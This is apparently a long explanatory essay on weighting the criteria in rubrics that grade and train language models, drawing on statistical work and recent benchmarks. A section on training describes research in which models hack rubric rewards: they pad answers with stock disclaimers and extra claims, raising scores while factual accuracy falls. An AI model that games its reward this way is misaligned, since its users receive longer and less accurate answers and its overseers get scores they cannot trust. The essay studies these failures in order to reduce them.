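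The simplest alternative is to average the weights. *Developing Quality of Medication Error Reports (QoMER)* does this with nine indicators, which each participant weighted 1, 3 or 5. For the chest-pain rubric, averaging the two physicians' shares gives X a score of 0.57 and Y a score of 0.52. This gap of 0.05 hides the physicians' disagreement, since one prefers X by 0.18 and the other prefers Y by 0.08.

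Average weights also depend on which experts are included. In *Development and validation of a digital learning resource quality evaluation framework*, 26 experts made Saaty-style pairwise comparisons, and 11 of them contradicted themselves too often to pass the usual consistency test. Excluding those 11 reversed the order of the two lower-weighted dimensions. The choice of method changed one dimension's weight by as much as 35%.

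Developers can show this disagreement by publishing several sets of weights and the score under each. This takes almost no extra work, because the grader's verdicts stay the same and only the sum changes. It also guards against developers choosing whichever weights suit them. *The problem with composite indicators*, which discusses hospital ratings, warns that different weights might allow a hospital to reach almost any rank. For X and Y, readers would see that the result depends on which physician's weights are used. Training is harder, because a model needs a single reward for each answer and somebody has to decide how to combine the sets.

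A third approach is to give less weight to whatever people disagree about. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, use it to score the letters that hospitals send to a patient's other doctors. An earlier survey had asked physicians how important various features of these letters are. Each of the 12 items gets the weight

$$w = \text{mean importance} \times \frac{1}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

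The discharge diagnoses (mean 4.91, standard deviation 0.31) get the highest weight, 7.80. Contact details and organization (mean 3.67, standard deviation 0.91) get the lowest, 1.87. The diagnoses were rated only a third more important on average but count about four times as much, mostly because physicians agreed more closely about them. The published weights are lower than the formula gives, which for the diagnoses would be 15.8. All 12 are between 46% and 60% of the values calculated from the printed means and standard deviations, and the paper doesn't explain why.

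A more basic problem with the formula is that agreement about an item doesn't make it important. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the inverse of the coefficient of variation, so an item that everyone considers equally trivial can get a very high weight. If everyone gives the same number, the standard deviation is zero and the weight is infinite.

The formula, when applied to the two physicians' shares, gives a calm tone the same weight as emergency advice. It gives even more weight to advice on what to do while waiting. Y then scores 0.73 and X scores 0.50, although X scored higher under the plain average. Two authors are far too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, but a larger panel that agreed closely about tone could produce the same distortion.

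The weighting formula had little effect on the discharge letters' scores. Across 20 letters, the weighted scores correlated at 0.975 with scores that counted every item equally, and no letter's score changed by more than 4.7 percentage points. The choice of grader mattered more. Five physicians rated the same letters, and the most generous gave an average score 12.5 points higher than the strictest.

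## Do different weights change which answer or model comes out ahead?

Bentheim and colleagues' weights barely changed the discharge letters' scores, and the supervisors' weights barely changed the AI's marks for theses. But replacing one physician's points with another's put X ahead of Y. These results are compatible, and statistical work since the 1930s explains when to expect each.

### Why weights often matter little

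In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that when a score adds up enough measurements that correlate with one another, almost any set of weights gives nearly the same result. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, lists two conditions for this. Higher values must be better on every measurement, and the measurements must correlate positively, so that whoever does well on one tends to do well on the others.

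The correlation between two weighted scores is

$$r = \frac{w^\top S v}{\sqrt{(w^\top S w)(v^\top S v)}}$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are the two sets of weights, and $S$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each criterion varies from answer to answer and how much each pair varies together.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria, P and Q, that vary equally. One author counts P double and another counts Q double. If P and Q are uncorrelated, the two total scores correlate at 0.80, as Dawes notes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The correlation between the scores rises to 0.95 if P and Q correlate at 0.6, and falls to 0.38 if they correlate at −0.6.

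When two authors weight the same criteria differently, adding criteria makes their scores more similar only if the criteria correlate. If both authors pick every weight at random from 1 to 10 and the criteria are uncorrelated, their scores correlate at about 0.79 however long the rubric is. If each pair of criteria correlates at 0.3, the scores correlate at about 0.94 with 11 criteria and 0.98 with 50.

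Dawes showed the same effect in real predictions. In one data set, psychology students read ten facts about other students, such as test scores and peer ratings, and predicted those students' first-year grades. Dawes and a colleague replaced these judges with weighted sums of the same facts. They used weights inferred from the judges' predictions, random weights, equal weights, and the weights that fitted the data best. The random weights always had the right sign, so a higher test score never counted against a student. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

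| Prediction | Judges | Judges' weights | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses under a set formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

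Equal weights beat both the judges and the judges' own weights in every row. The best-fitting weights do better still, partly because they fit chance patterns in the data. When researchers tested them on new cases, their correlation with grades dropped to 0.57, below the 0.60 for equal weights. The exception is the psychiatric data, where 861 patients were enough for the fitted weights to keep their correlation of 0.46 on new cases, well above that of equal weights.

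Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing which information to consider than at combining it. If this also holds for rubrics, a physician's choice of criteria matters more than the points attached to them.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a rubric usually has no outcome, like a grade, that would reveal the best weights. But Wilks showed that two weighted scores will be similar whether or not either is right, so his result doesn't depend on having such an outcome.

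Wainer explains that imperfect weights reduce predictive accuracy so little because the loss grows with the square of the error in the weight. If the ideal weight for a standardized measurement is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 leaves another 1% of the outcome's total variation unexplained, and a weight of 0.6 leaves another 9%. His theorem covers ideal weights between 0.25 and 0.75, all of which he replaces with 0.5. He also quotes the psychologist Bert Green, who says that test makers have added up their items without weighting them since the Army Alpha, an early American army intelligence test. Most attempts to weight the items differently brought little improvement.

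### Where the argument fails

Rubrics only partly meet these conditions. Covering more facts makes an answer longer, so completeness and brevity probably correlate negatively. Rubric authors who disagree about the relative importance of the two can produce very different scores.

Rubric weights can also be much more unequal than those in Wainer's theorem, where the largest is three times the smallest. The chest-pain points differ by a factor of ten and the weights in MBABench-2.0 by a factor of about 130. If criteria A to F are uncorrelated and equally variable, equal weights produce scores that correlate at 0.83 with the first physician's, but at only 0.59 with scores based on the swing weights, which give emergency care two thirds of the total.

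The two physicians' weights are much closer to each other than that. Under the same assumptions, their scores correlate at

$$\frac{141}{\sqrt{162 \times 130}} = 0.97$$

The 141 comes from multiplying the two physicians' points for each criterion and adding the results. The 162 and 130 are the sums of each physician's squared points.

Two physicians' scores can have a correlation of 0.97 and still rank some pairs of answers differently. Suppose half of all answers meet each criterion, independently of the others. The two physicians would then put about 2.5% of random pairs in opposite orders. They would do so for 62.5% of pairs like X and Y, where one answer has the emergency advice and the other has B, C and D instead. Reversals are rare overall because the physicians differ over how to weigh emergency advice against background information, and few pairs require that choice.

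If one answer meets every criterion that another meets and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. Weights can change which answer comes out ahead only when each meets a criterion that the other misses.

Dawes describes a case from Denver in the 1970s, when the police wanted a new handgun bullet and critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and ballistics experts rated the available bullets on three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

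In a footnote, Dawes adds that the experts' ratings made all but eight bullets inferior overall to some other bullet, so any weights would have picked one of those eight. The weights still determined which of the eight the police would carry, and someone who cared mainly about bystanders might have chosen differently.

### Points that separate nothing

A criterion's nominal weight is the number of points the rubric assigns to it. Its effective weight is how much it contributes to the differences between scores, which depends on both its points and how many answers meet it. If every answer meets a criterion, its effective weight is zero, however many points it carries.

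For uncorrelated yes-or-no criteria, each one's share of the variation in scores is

$$\frac{w_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_j w_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)}$$

where $w_i$ is the number of points and $p_i$ is the share of answers that meet the criterion. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the answers meet it. If 95% of answers to the man with chest tightness advise emergency care and 50% explain the warning signs, warning signs account for more of the variation, although they carry half as many points.

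*Autorubric* tests AI graders on a university chemistry exam that shows how large the difference can be. In one question, 298 students explained how the law of multiple proportions supports the existence of atoms. The exam data didn't include the point values, so *Autorubric* inferred them from the students' marks. The points below are rounded, and the last column applies the formula.

| Criterion | Points | Students who met it | Share of points | Share of variation |
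|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mass of one element | 1 | 89.3% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Uses mass data | 1 | 88.6% | 12.5% | 5% |
| Elements combine into compounds | 1 | 88.3% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Whole-number ratio | 1 | 93.0% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Whole numbers imply indivisible units | 2 | 80.5% | 25% | 34% |
| The indivisible unit is the atom | 2 | 67.8% | 25% | 47% |

The last two criteria have half the points but account for about four fifths of the variation. The formula ignores correlations between criteria, but students who met one criterion tended to meet others. The variance of their scores was about 3.1, and it would have been 1.9 if the criteria had been independent. Positive correlation of this kind makes the exact weights less important.

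Dawes standardized every variable before testing equal weights, so that all varied by the same amount and the weights were equal in effect. He calls it nonsensical to add up test scores and grades without standardizing them first. ClinConsensus gives each of its 30 criteria one point, but a criterion that half of the answers meet still influences the ranking far more than one that nearly all of them meet.

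Lowering the points for emergency advice because most answers already include it would be a mistake, since the criterion exists for the few that leave it out. Effective weight describes how much a criterion separates a whole set of answers, so it can be tiny even when the criterion decides the score of a single answer whose omission could be fatal.

### Reweighting a consulting benchmark

One recent AI benchmark recalculated its results with different weights. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI agents that research a question and write a report. Each report went through about 15 yes-or-no checks, and a former consultant rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

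- accuracy of facts and sources
- analytical rigour
- relevance
- correct execution of calculations and other operations
- format

The checks and the ratings each made up half of a score from 0 to 100. A zero on any of the five criteria reduced the whole score to zero.

OpenAI's o3-deep-research averaged 61.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 38.5. Asthana and colleagues then raised the share of the consultants' ratings from 50% to 60%, 65% and 75%. In a fourth version, they weighted the checks and each of the five criteria by how closely they tracked whether a report was good enough to accept. The order of the agents stayed the same every time, and no average moved by more than 1.3 points. (Several passages in the paper state the order backwards, but the averages in its tables support this one.)

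This was a fairly mild test because the order had little chance to change. All the alternatives shifted weight from the checks to the ratings, and these two halves of the score correlated at 0.80. If the halves vary equally, the original score and the version with 75% on the ratings would correlate at 0.99, before applying the rule about zeros.

A result that holds under different weights can still be unreliable in other ways. The gap between o3 and Claude was statistically significant, but the gap between o3 and Gemini wasn't, so o3 and Gemini might switch places on another 70 tasks.

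The rules for combining the scores mattered more than the weights. Without the rule about zeros, Claude's average would have been 50.2 instead of 38.5, because 29 of its 70 reports had at least one zero. o3's average would have risen by less than 0.1. Gemini won the most tasks, with 26.3 to o3's 24.8 when ties are shared, but o3 had the higher average because it failed badly less often.

### Weights from a model's comparisons

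A benchmark average can hide many changes in individual comparisons. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested weights on single pairs of answers from six benchmarks. In each pair, a label marks the better answer, based on human preference or, in some cases, correctness. A set of weights gets a pair right if the better answer scores higher.

Their method is a simplified version of Saaty's pairwise comparison, with a language model in place of the expert:

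1. The model sees the user's question, the full rubric and two criteria, and says which criterion is more important or that neither is.
2. It compares the same two criteria again in the opposite order. A preference counts only if both answers agree, because models often favour whichever option comes first.
3. Each preference becomes a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1, so the model never has to say how much more important a criterion is. Saaty's calculation turns all the ratios into weights.
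4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with its earlier judgments and reasons in view. The new set replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

If the model ranked emergency advice above warning signs, and both above brevity, a ratio of 3 would give them weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. With this ratio, no weight can be more than nine times another (the square of the ratio). The method therefore limits how far weights can differ, as a ten-point scale does, unless the developer picks a larger ratio. Weighting a rubric with 11 criteria once also takes 110 comparisons.

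Yang and colleagues compared their method with equal weights and seven other methods, using the same criteria and the same grader's verdicts. The table shows the share of pairs that equal weights, two of the other methods and the new method each got right. In the "direct numbers" column, a model assigned all the weights at once. In the "less overlap" column, a program gave less weight to criteria that the same answers tended to meet, regardless of their importance.

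| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct numbers | Less overlap | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

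Pairwise comparison did best on all six benchmarks, beating equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model directly for numbers barely improved on equal weights and sometimes did worse. Gunjal and colleagues' method, which chooses a label and then converts it into a number, beat direct numbers on five of the six benchmarks. This supports the idea that a few coarse levels are easier to use consistently than a free scale.

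A program that adjusted weights for overlap between criteria, without regard to their importance, came within 0.3 percentage points of the best method on two benchmarks. Much of the harm from equal weights may therefore come from counting the same thing several times, as the bank rubric did with borrowing. An author could fix that by merging the overlapping criteria, without deciding what matters most.

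However, better weights corrected only a small share of the errors. On RubricBench, the best method still got about one pair in five wrong. Changing the grader had a much larger effect. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 58.9% to 80.2% depending on which model graded the answers.

Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look better than it is, although every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest competing method on average across four benchmarks. They also removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so the experiment shows that a model's weights can beat equal weights, but not whether they beat an expert's. They write that in specialized fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge which criteria are important, and they suggest adding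 comparisons made by experts.

The weights made a larger difference in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on real users' requests, with rubrics written by another model. They measured how often each model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow general instructions, after correcting for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Less overlap | Pairwise comparison |
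|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

For the smallest model, training with pairwise weights produced almost three times the gain of training with equal weights. Pairwise weights also came first on nearly all the other measures. But Gunjal and colleagues found that removing importance labels from their medical rubrics did no harm. The two experiments used different models, rubrics and tests, so they don't settle how much weights matter in training. Training shifts a model's answers toward those that score more points, however, so an error in the weights can do more harm there than in scoring a fixed set of answers.

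### Averages and single answers

Averages over many tasks hide disagreement between graders as well as between authors. The two AI graders in *Autorubric* ranked three research systems in the same order overall, but agreed on the full ranking for only 15 of the 65 questions. They agreed on the best system for 57% of the questions, compared with 33% expected by chance.

Sensible weights can reduce the effect of such disagreements if graders are least reliable on minor criteria. These two graders agreed least on criteria worth 1 point, even after correcting for chance agreement. The corrected figures are 0.48 for 1 point, 0.57 for 2 and 0.53 for 3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The 1-point criteria make up 35% of the list but only about 20% of the points, so equal weights would give the least reliable verdicts more influence. However, the differences are small, and the graders did not agree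 most on the most important criteria.

When authors' differences are random, averaging over many conversations largely cancels them out, so one physician's unusually high weight for tone has little effect on the overall result. If replacing the author of each rubric typically changed the gap between two models by 0.10 on a single conversation, in either direction, the average gap would typically change by about 0.012 over 70 tasks and by about 0.0014 over HealthBench's 5,000 conversations.

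Averaging over many authors can't remove a preference that most of them share. If nearly all physicians undervalue brevity, adding more physicians only makes the biased average more precise. A useful test on HealthBench or PRBench would therefore recalculate the scores twice, once with the weights shuffled within each rubric to see whether individual choices matter, and once with the weight of every safety criterion raised to see whether a shared priority matters. Shuffling would probably change the average scores little, but raising the safety weights could change them much more.

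On the women's health benchmark WHBench, a small change in weights might be enough to change which model comes out ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by only 0.3 points, although its rate of unsafe answers was 20.5 percentage points lower. An answer loses roughly 7 points for failing either the criterion on unsafe advice or the one on unsafe omissions. If most of the unsafe answers failed only one of the two, the difference in safety accounted for about 1.4 points in Claude's favor, more than four times its lead. Without those two criteria, GPT-5.4 would probably have come first.

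One heavy criterion can determine most of a single answer's score. An answer that meets every criterion except telling the man with chest tightness to call an ambulance scores 0.83 with equal weights, 0.62 with the first physician's points, 0.55 with the second's and 0.33 with the swing weights. If one answer in a hundred is like this, those answers lower the model's average by only 0.005 more with swing weights than with equal weights.

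## What does a model learn when it is trained on the points?

A badly chosen weight does more harm in training than in scoring because training moves the model towards whichever points are easiest to earn. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points each for something a model can add in one stock sentence and something that takes careful reasoning. The model will usually learn the stock sentence first, because it happens to write it more often and gets a higher reward each time.

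The usual algorithm for comparing a group of answers to one question is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It measures how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the reward of answer $j$, $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and std($R$) is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes similar answers more likely if $A_j$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

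Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the author's points. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to the man with chest tightness, and they differ only in that half are brief. Brevity is worth 1 point of 26, so the rewards differ by only 0.04. But the standard deviation is only about 0.02, so $A_j$ is about +1 for the brief answers and −1 for the others. The values would be the same if the answers differed only in that half gave the emergency advice, which is worth ten times as much. The size of a weight matters only when answers in the same group differ on more than one criterion.

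### Presence and faults

A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout. A fault criterion concerns something the answer should avoid, such as a wrong claim or needless content. Either kind can carry positive or negative points. "Contains no incorrect statements" is a fault criterion even when it carries positive points. The haemophilia rubric's −10 for failing to direct the clinician to emergency help works like a presence criterion, because adding one sentence avoids the penalty.

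Adding text helps a response meet presence criteria but does not help it avoid faults. In the chest-pain rubric, an extra paragraph can earn 4 or 5 points and lose at most the 1 point for brevity, unless it includes a definite diagnosis of indigestion.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect of training a model on rubric scores in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection in which language models, not professionals, generated both the criteria and the weights.

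A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what a grader has to check. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how far the trained model's answers met criteria of that type before and after its medical training, which used a fairly accurate grader.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
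| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All fault criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

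The model tended to improve more on criteria that were easy to meet than on those that carried the most points. Criteria requiring specific facts carry almost half the points, but the model improved on them by only 12.5 percentage points, since it has to know each fact to meet them. Disclaimers carry a twelfth of the points, and the model improved on them by 34.9 percentage points, probably because the same advice to consult a doctor fits nearly every medical question.

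The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given question, longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but about the same number of fault criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more wrong claims, though the proportion of claims that were wrong was no higher. So the extra mistakes seem to come mainly from making more claims.

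Three stronger models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the trained model's answers met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria.

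But the judges who preferred the untrained model had been told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions themselves give accuracy more weight than coverage, and a reader who values coverage more might choose differently. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe the link between the rubrics' make-up and the model's behaviour as correlational, because they didn't train a second model on a more balanced rubric.

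The medical model showed a similar but weaker pattern on HealthBench, where fault criteria have 22.5% of the weight. After training, it met 49.3% of presence criteria, up from 40.6%, while its rate on fault criteria stayed at about 71%. Its overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub questions.

Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effect on HealthBench consistent with its better-balanced rubrics. But the model never trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers declined less there. HealthBench's different questions are a more likely reason.

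### Raising the penalties

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) tested raising the weight of fault criteria, using the same small model and RubricHub's medical questions. Ryu, Kim and colleagues argue that a rubric writer can list what an answer should contain but not every way it can go wrong. Each extra sentence might earn points, and breaking one of the few fault criteria loses few points, so the weights of these criteria understate their role as the only protection against padding and errors.

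The grader therefore also labels each criterion as presence or fault while it checks an answer, and chooses a new weight for each fault criterion. The new weight can't be lower than the original. An answer that breaks a fault criterion should lose at least as many points as it could gain by meeting more presence criteria. A criterion that decides whether anyone can trust the answer may count several times as much as the heaviest criterion on the original rubric.

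This barely changed the model's answers. In the table, recall is the share of the rubric's points that answers earn, and precision is the share of their sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The last column shows how often a judge preferred an answer to the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Characters | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
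| Original weights | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Heavier fault criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two general fault criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Recall and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

One example shows how a response can reach 9,000 characters. A user asks whether allergies can cause a cough and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on the original weights answers, signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts again. It suggests cetirizine, an antihistamine, four times and also lists the signs of a severe allergic reaction.

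Heavier penalties didn't stop this, likely for several reasons. A larger weight has no effect on a rubric that has no fault criterion. A yes-or-no criterion such as "contains no errors" deducts the same number of points for one error as for ten, so padding added after the first error brings no further penalty. If every answer in a group contains an error, they all receive the same penalty, which leaves GRPO no difference to train on.

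The test also doesn't show what effect heavier penalties set by a physician would have. The grader set its weights separately for each answer, partly according to how much damage a fault had done, so it could penalize two answers to the same question differently.

### Rewarding precision

Ryu and colleagues propose a different reward, called FORK, which judges the whole answer and not only the parts that a criterion mentions:

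1. A model splits the answer into sentences.
2. The grader matches sentences to the criteria they help to meet. Each criterion has one credit, which its sentences share equally, so three sentences that repeat one warning get a third each.
3. The grader sets a minimum credit for the answer. Sentences that reach it count as necessary.
4. The grader separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

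Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that pass both tests. The reward combines it with recall $R$:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, recall and precision count equally, and a higher $\beta$ favours recall. Low recall or low precision reduces the reward sharply, so a model can't make up for padding by covering a few more points.

Answer Z, the nine-paragraph reply that mentions the ambulance only at the end, has a recall of 0.96. If only a third of its sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.50. Answer X has a recall of 0.50, and if both of its sentences are necessary and correct, its reward is 0.67. X therefore scores higher than Z, with no change to the physician's points. But if every sentence in Y is necessary and correct, Y gets 0.73 and still scores higher than X without mentioning emergency care. Precision penalizes padding but doesn't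 penalize leaving out emergency care, so a gate would still be needed for that.

In the experiment, FORK cut answer length by about 60% compared with training on the original weights. The judge rated factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 3.77 for the original weights and 4.90 for the untrained model. With $\beta$ at 1.25, recall was 35.8%, the same as with ordinary training, and the answers were still less than half as long.

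The judge's instructions, the same as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, favour short, accurate answers, so the 68.0% partly measures what FORK trains for. With different instructions, the judge preferred FORK's answers more often, 84.8% of the time.

FORK still needs good rubrics. A sentence that matches no criterion gets no credit and never counts as necessary, even if it is true and important. If a physician forgot to list a dangerous drug interaction, ordinary training would not reward the model for mentioning it, and FORK would penalize the model for doing so.

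The author's points also count for less. They affect recall, but in the necessity test a 10-point criterion earns the same single credit as a 1-point one. The developer, rather than the physician, chooses a new weight, $\beta$, which sets how much completeness to give up for accuracy and brevity.

### Weights that move during training

Both of these studies used machine-made weights, but a model can also exploit points set by physicians. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, and the reward rose while scores from a stricter panel of graders fell. One reason was that the training grader often gave points for things the answers didn't contain. When Fan and Yoon deleted the content that had earned a point, GPT-4o-mini still awarded the point 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. If a grader awards points whether or not an answer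 meets a criterion, raising the criterion's weight won't teach the model to meet it.

Their method therefore gives credit only for content that the answer contains and supports. It also rewrites unclear criteria and changes the weights as training goes on. Each criterion belongs to one of four severity classes with a base weight $\omega_h$: nice-to-have (4), should-have (5), must-have (6) and contraindication (8), which covers harmful content. After each stage of training, a separate check measures how often the model fails each group of criteria, and the weights move:

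$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the group's adjustment, which starts at 0. $L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar{L}$ is the average over all groups, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. Groups that the model fails more often than average gain weight, and the others lose it.

Unchecked, this rule would soon replace the physicians' priorities with the model's weaknesses, because a failure rate measures how hard something is for the model, not how much it matters to a patient. Suppose the model fails a nice-to-have group 80% of the time and a must-have group 10% of the time, and the average failure rate is 40%. The ratio between their weights shifts about 7% toward the nice-to-have group after each stage. If the failure rates stay the same, the nice-to-have criteria count for more than the must-haves after six stages.

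Fan and Yoon prevent this with limits. No weight can rise by more than 20% or fall by more than about 17%, so a nice-to-have criterion reaches at most 4.8 and a must-have never drops below 5. This cap isn't enough for neighbouring classes, because a should-have could fall to 4.2 while a nice-to-have rose to 4.8. A further rule therefore keeps the four classes in order, although it applies only among criteria of the same type. (The types reflect whether a criterion changes when one fact in the question does, such as the patient's age.)

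Keeping the criteria in the same order doesn't preserve the trade-offs between them, however. The base weights differ by at most a factor of two, while HealthBench's scale allows a factor of ten. If the chest-pain rubric counted emergency advice as a must-have, warning signs and advice on waiting as should-haves, and the other three positive criteria as nice-to-haves, the share given to emergency advice would fall from 38% to 21%. Y's lead over X would grow from 0.08 to 0.14, even before any weight changed from its base value.

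On the accuracy criteria of a hard subset of HealthBench, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% before training, 10.6% after ordinary GRPO and 13.0% with MetaRubric, which rewrites the criteria as well as changing their weights. When the researchers switched off individual parts of the method, they found that rewriting mattered more on HealthBench and changing the weights mattered more on questions about dental X-rays. Each result comes from a single training run.

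Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh model on MetaRubric's final rubric, held fixed. It scored only 9.0%, less than a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The final weights therefore probably suited a model that had already learned the rest, rather than being a better account of what matters in a medical answer.

### A case where the choice of weights hardly mattered

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, found little difference between two ways of setting rubric weights. They trained AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search or file systems, on 2,353 artificial tasks, most of them harmful requests. Their rubrics have four parts: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user.

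In one version, a language model chose weights for the four parts separately for each task, while in the other, the weights were fixed for each kind of task. The fixed weights for harmful requests, for example, were 3.0 for tool use, 0.5 for inputs, 2.5 for the response and 0 for helpfulness. Across three models, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with the fixed weights. Scores for using tools correctly differed by at most 1 point in either direction.

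This is consistent with the idea that weights shape what a model learns, because the two versions may have had similar weights. A sample rubric in the paper gives the four parts weights of 3.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0. If scores on the parts vary equally and independently, totals under those weights correlate at 0.90 with totals under the fixed weights for harmful requests.

Larger changes did have an effect. With Qwen3-8B, removing the part on safe responses lowered the safety score by 12.0 points, and removing the part on tool use lowered it by 5.7. Removing the part on inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but made the agent worse at its tasks.

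The rubrics also left fewer easy points to find. Many of their criteria forbid something, such as calling a certain tool or passing on a password, so avoiding faults earned a substantial share of the reward from the start. Programs checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused, which makes it harder to earn points with vague or padded text. Loye and colleagues varied the weights of four broad parts, not of individual criteria. MetaRubric compares changing weights with fixed ones, and Yang and colleagues compared the pairwise weights that improved training mainly with equal weights, so the three studies address different questions.

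None of these four studies trained models on weights from two professional groups. Language models generated RubricHub's weights, MetaRubric started from physicians' points in its HealthBench runs, and the weights in RUBAS came from the researchers or a model. A direct test would have two groups, for example physicians and lawyers, weight the same criteria, and then train two copies of one model on the same questions, each with one group's weights. The copies might differ less than the points do, because a stock disclaimer is so easy to add that a model may learn to include one whether it is worth 2 points or 9.

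## Does anyone check the weights?

A physician who gives a stock disclaimer 9 points instead of 2 may never find out that the number was wrong. The grader will apply it, and a developer may train a model on it. There are three ways to check weights, and they catch different mistakes:

- In a review, a second person reads the rubric, sees the points and can object to them.
- In a panel check, several experts judge the criteria without seeing the author's points, and someone compares the results.
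- In a harm check, researchers find out what happens to people when an answer fails a criterion, and compare that with the points.

A review is the easiest check to pass, because a reviewer who sees +8 beside a sensible criterion will probably leave the number alone, even if she would have written 5 on a blank form. A panel check removes that influence, but everyone on the panel can overlook the same thing. Only a harm check compares the points with something other than opinion.

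### What the developers report

Several projects report some kind of review. A second expert edited every PRBench task, and lawyers merged several drafts of each LexRubric rubric, so more than one person saw those weights. Akyürek and colleagues later had independent experts review PRBench, but those experts judged the criteria, not the weights.

Several physicians validated HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, but most of its criteria apply to only one conversation each. Anyone who compared the points in the rubric that gives the same advice both +7 and −10 would have noticed the conflict. MBABench-2.0 says openly that its constants were set by judgment, and the WHBench paper doesn't say who chose the points.

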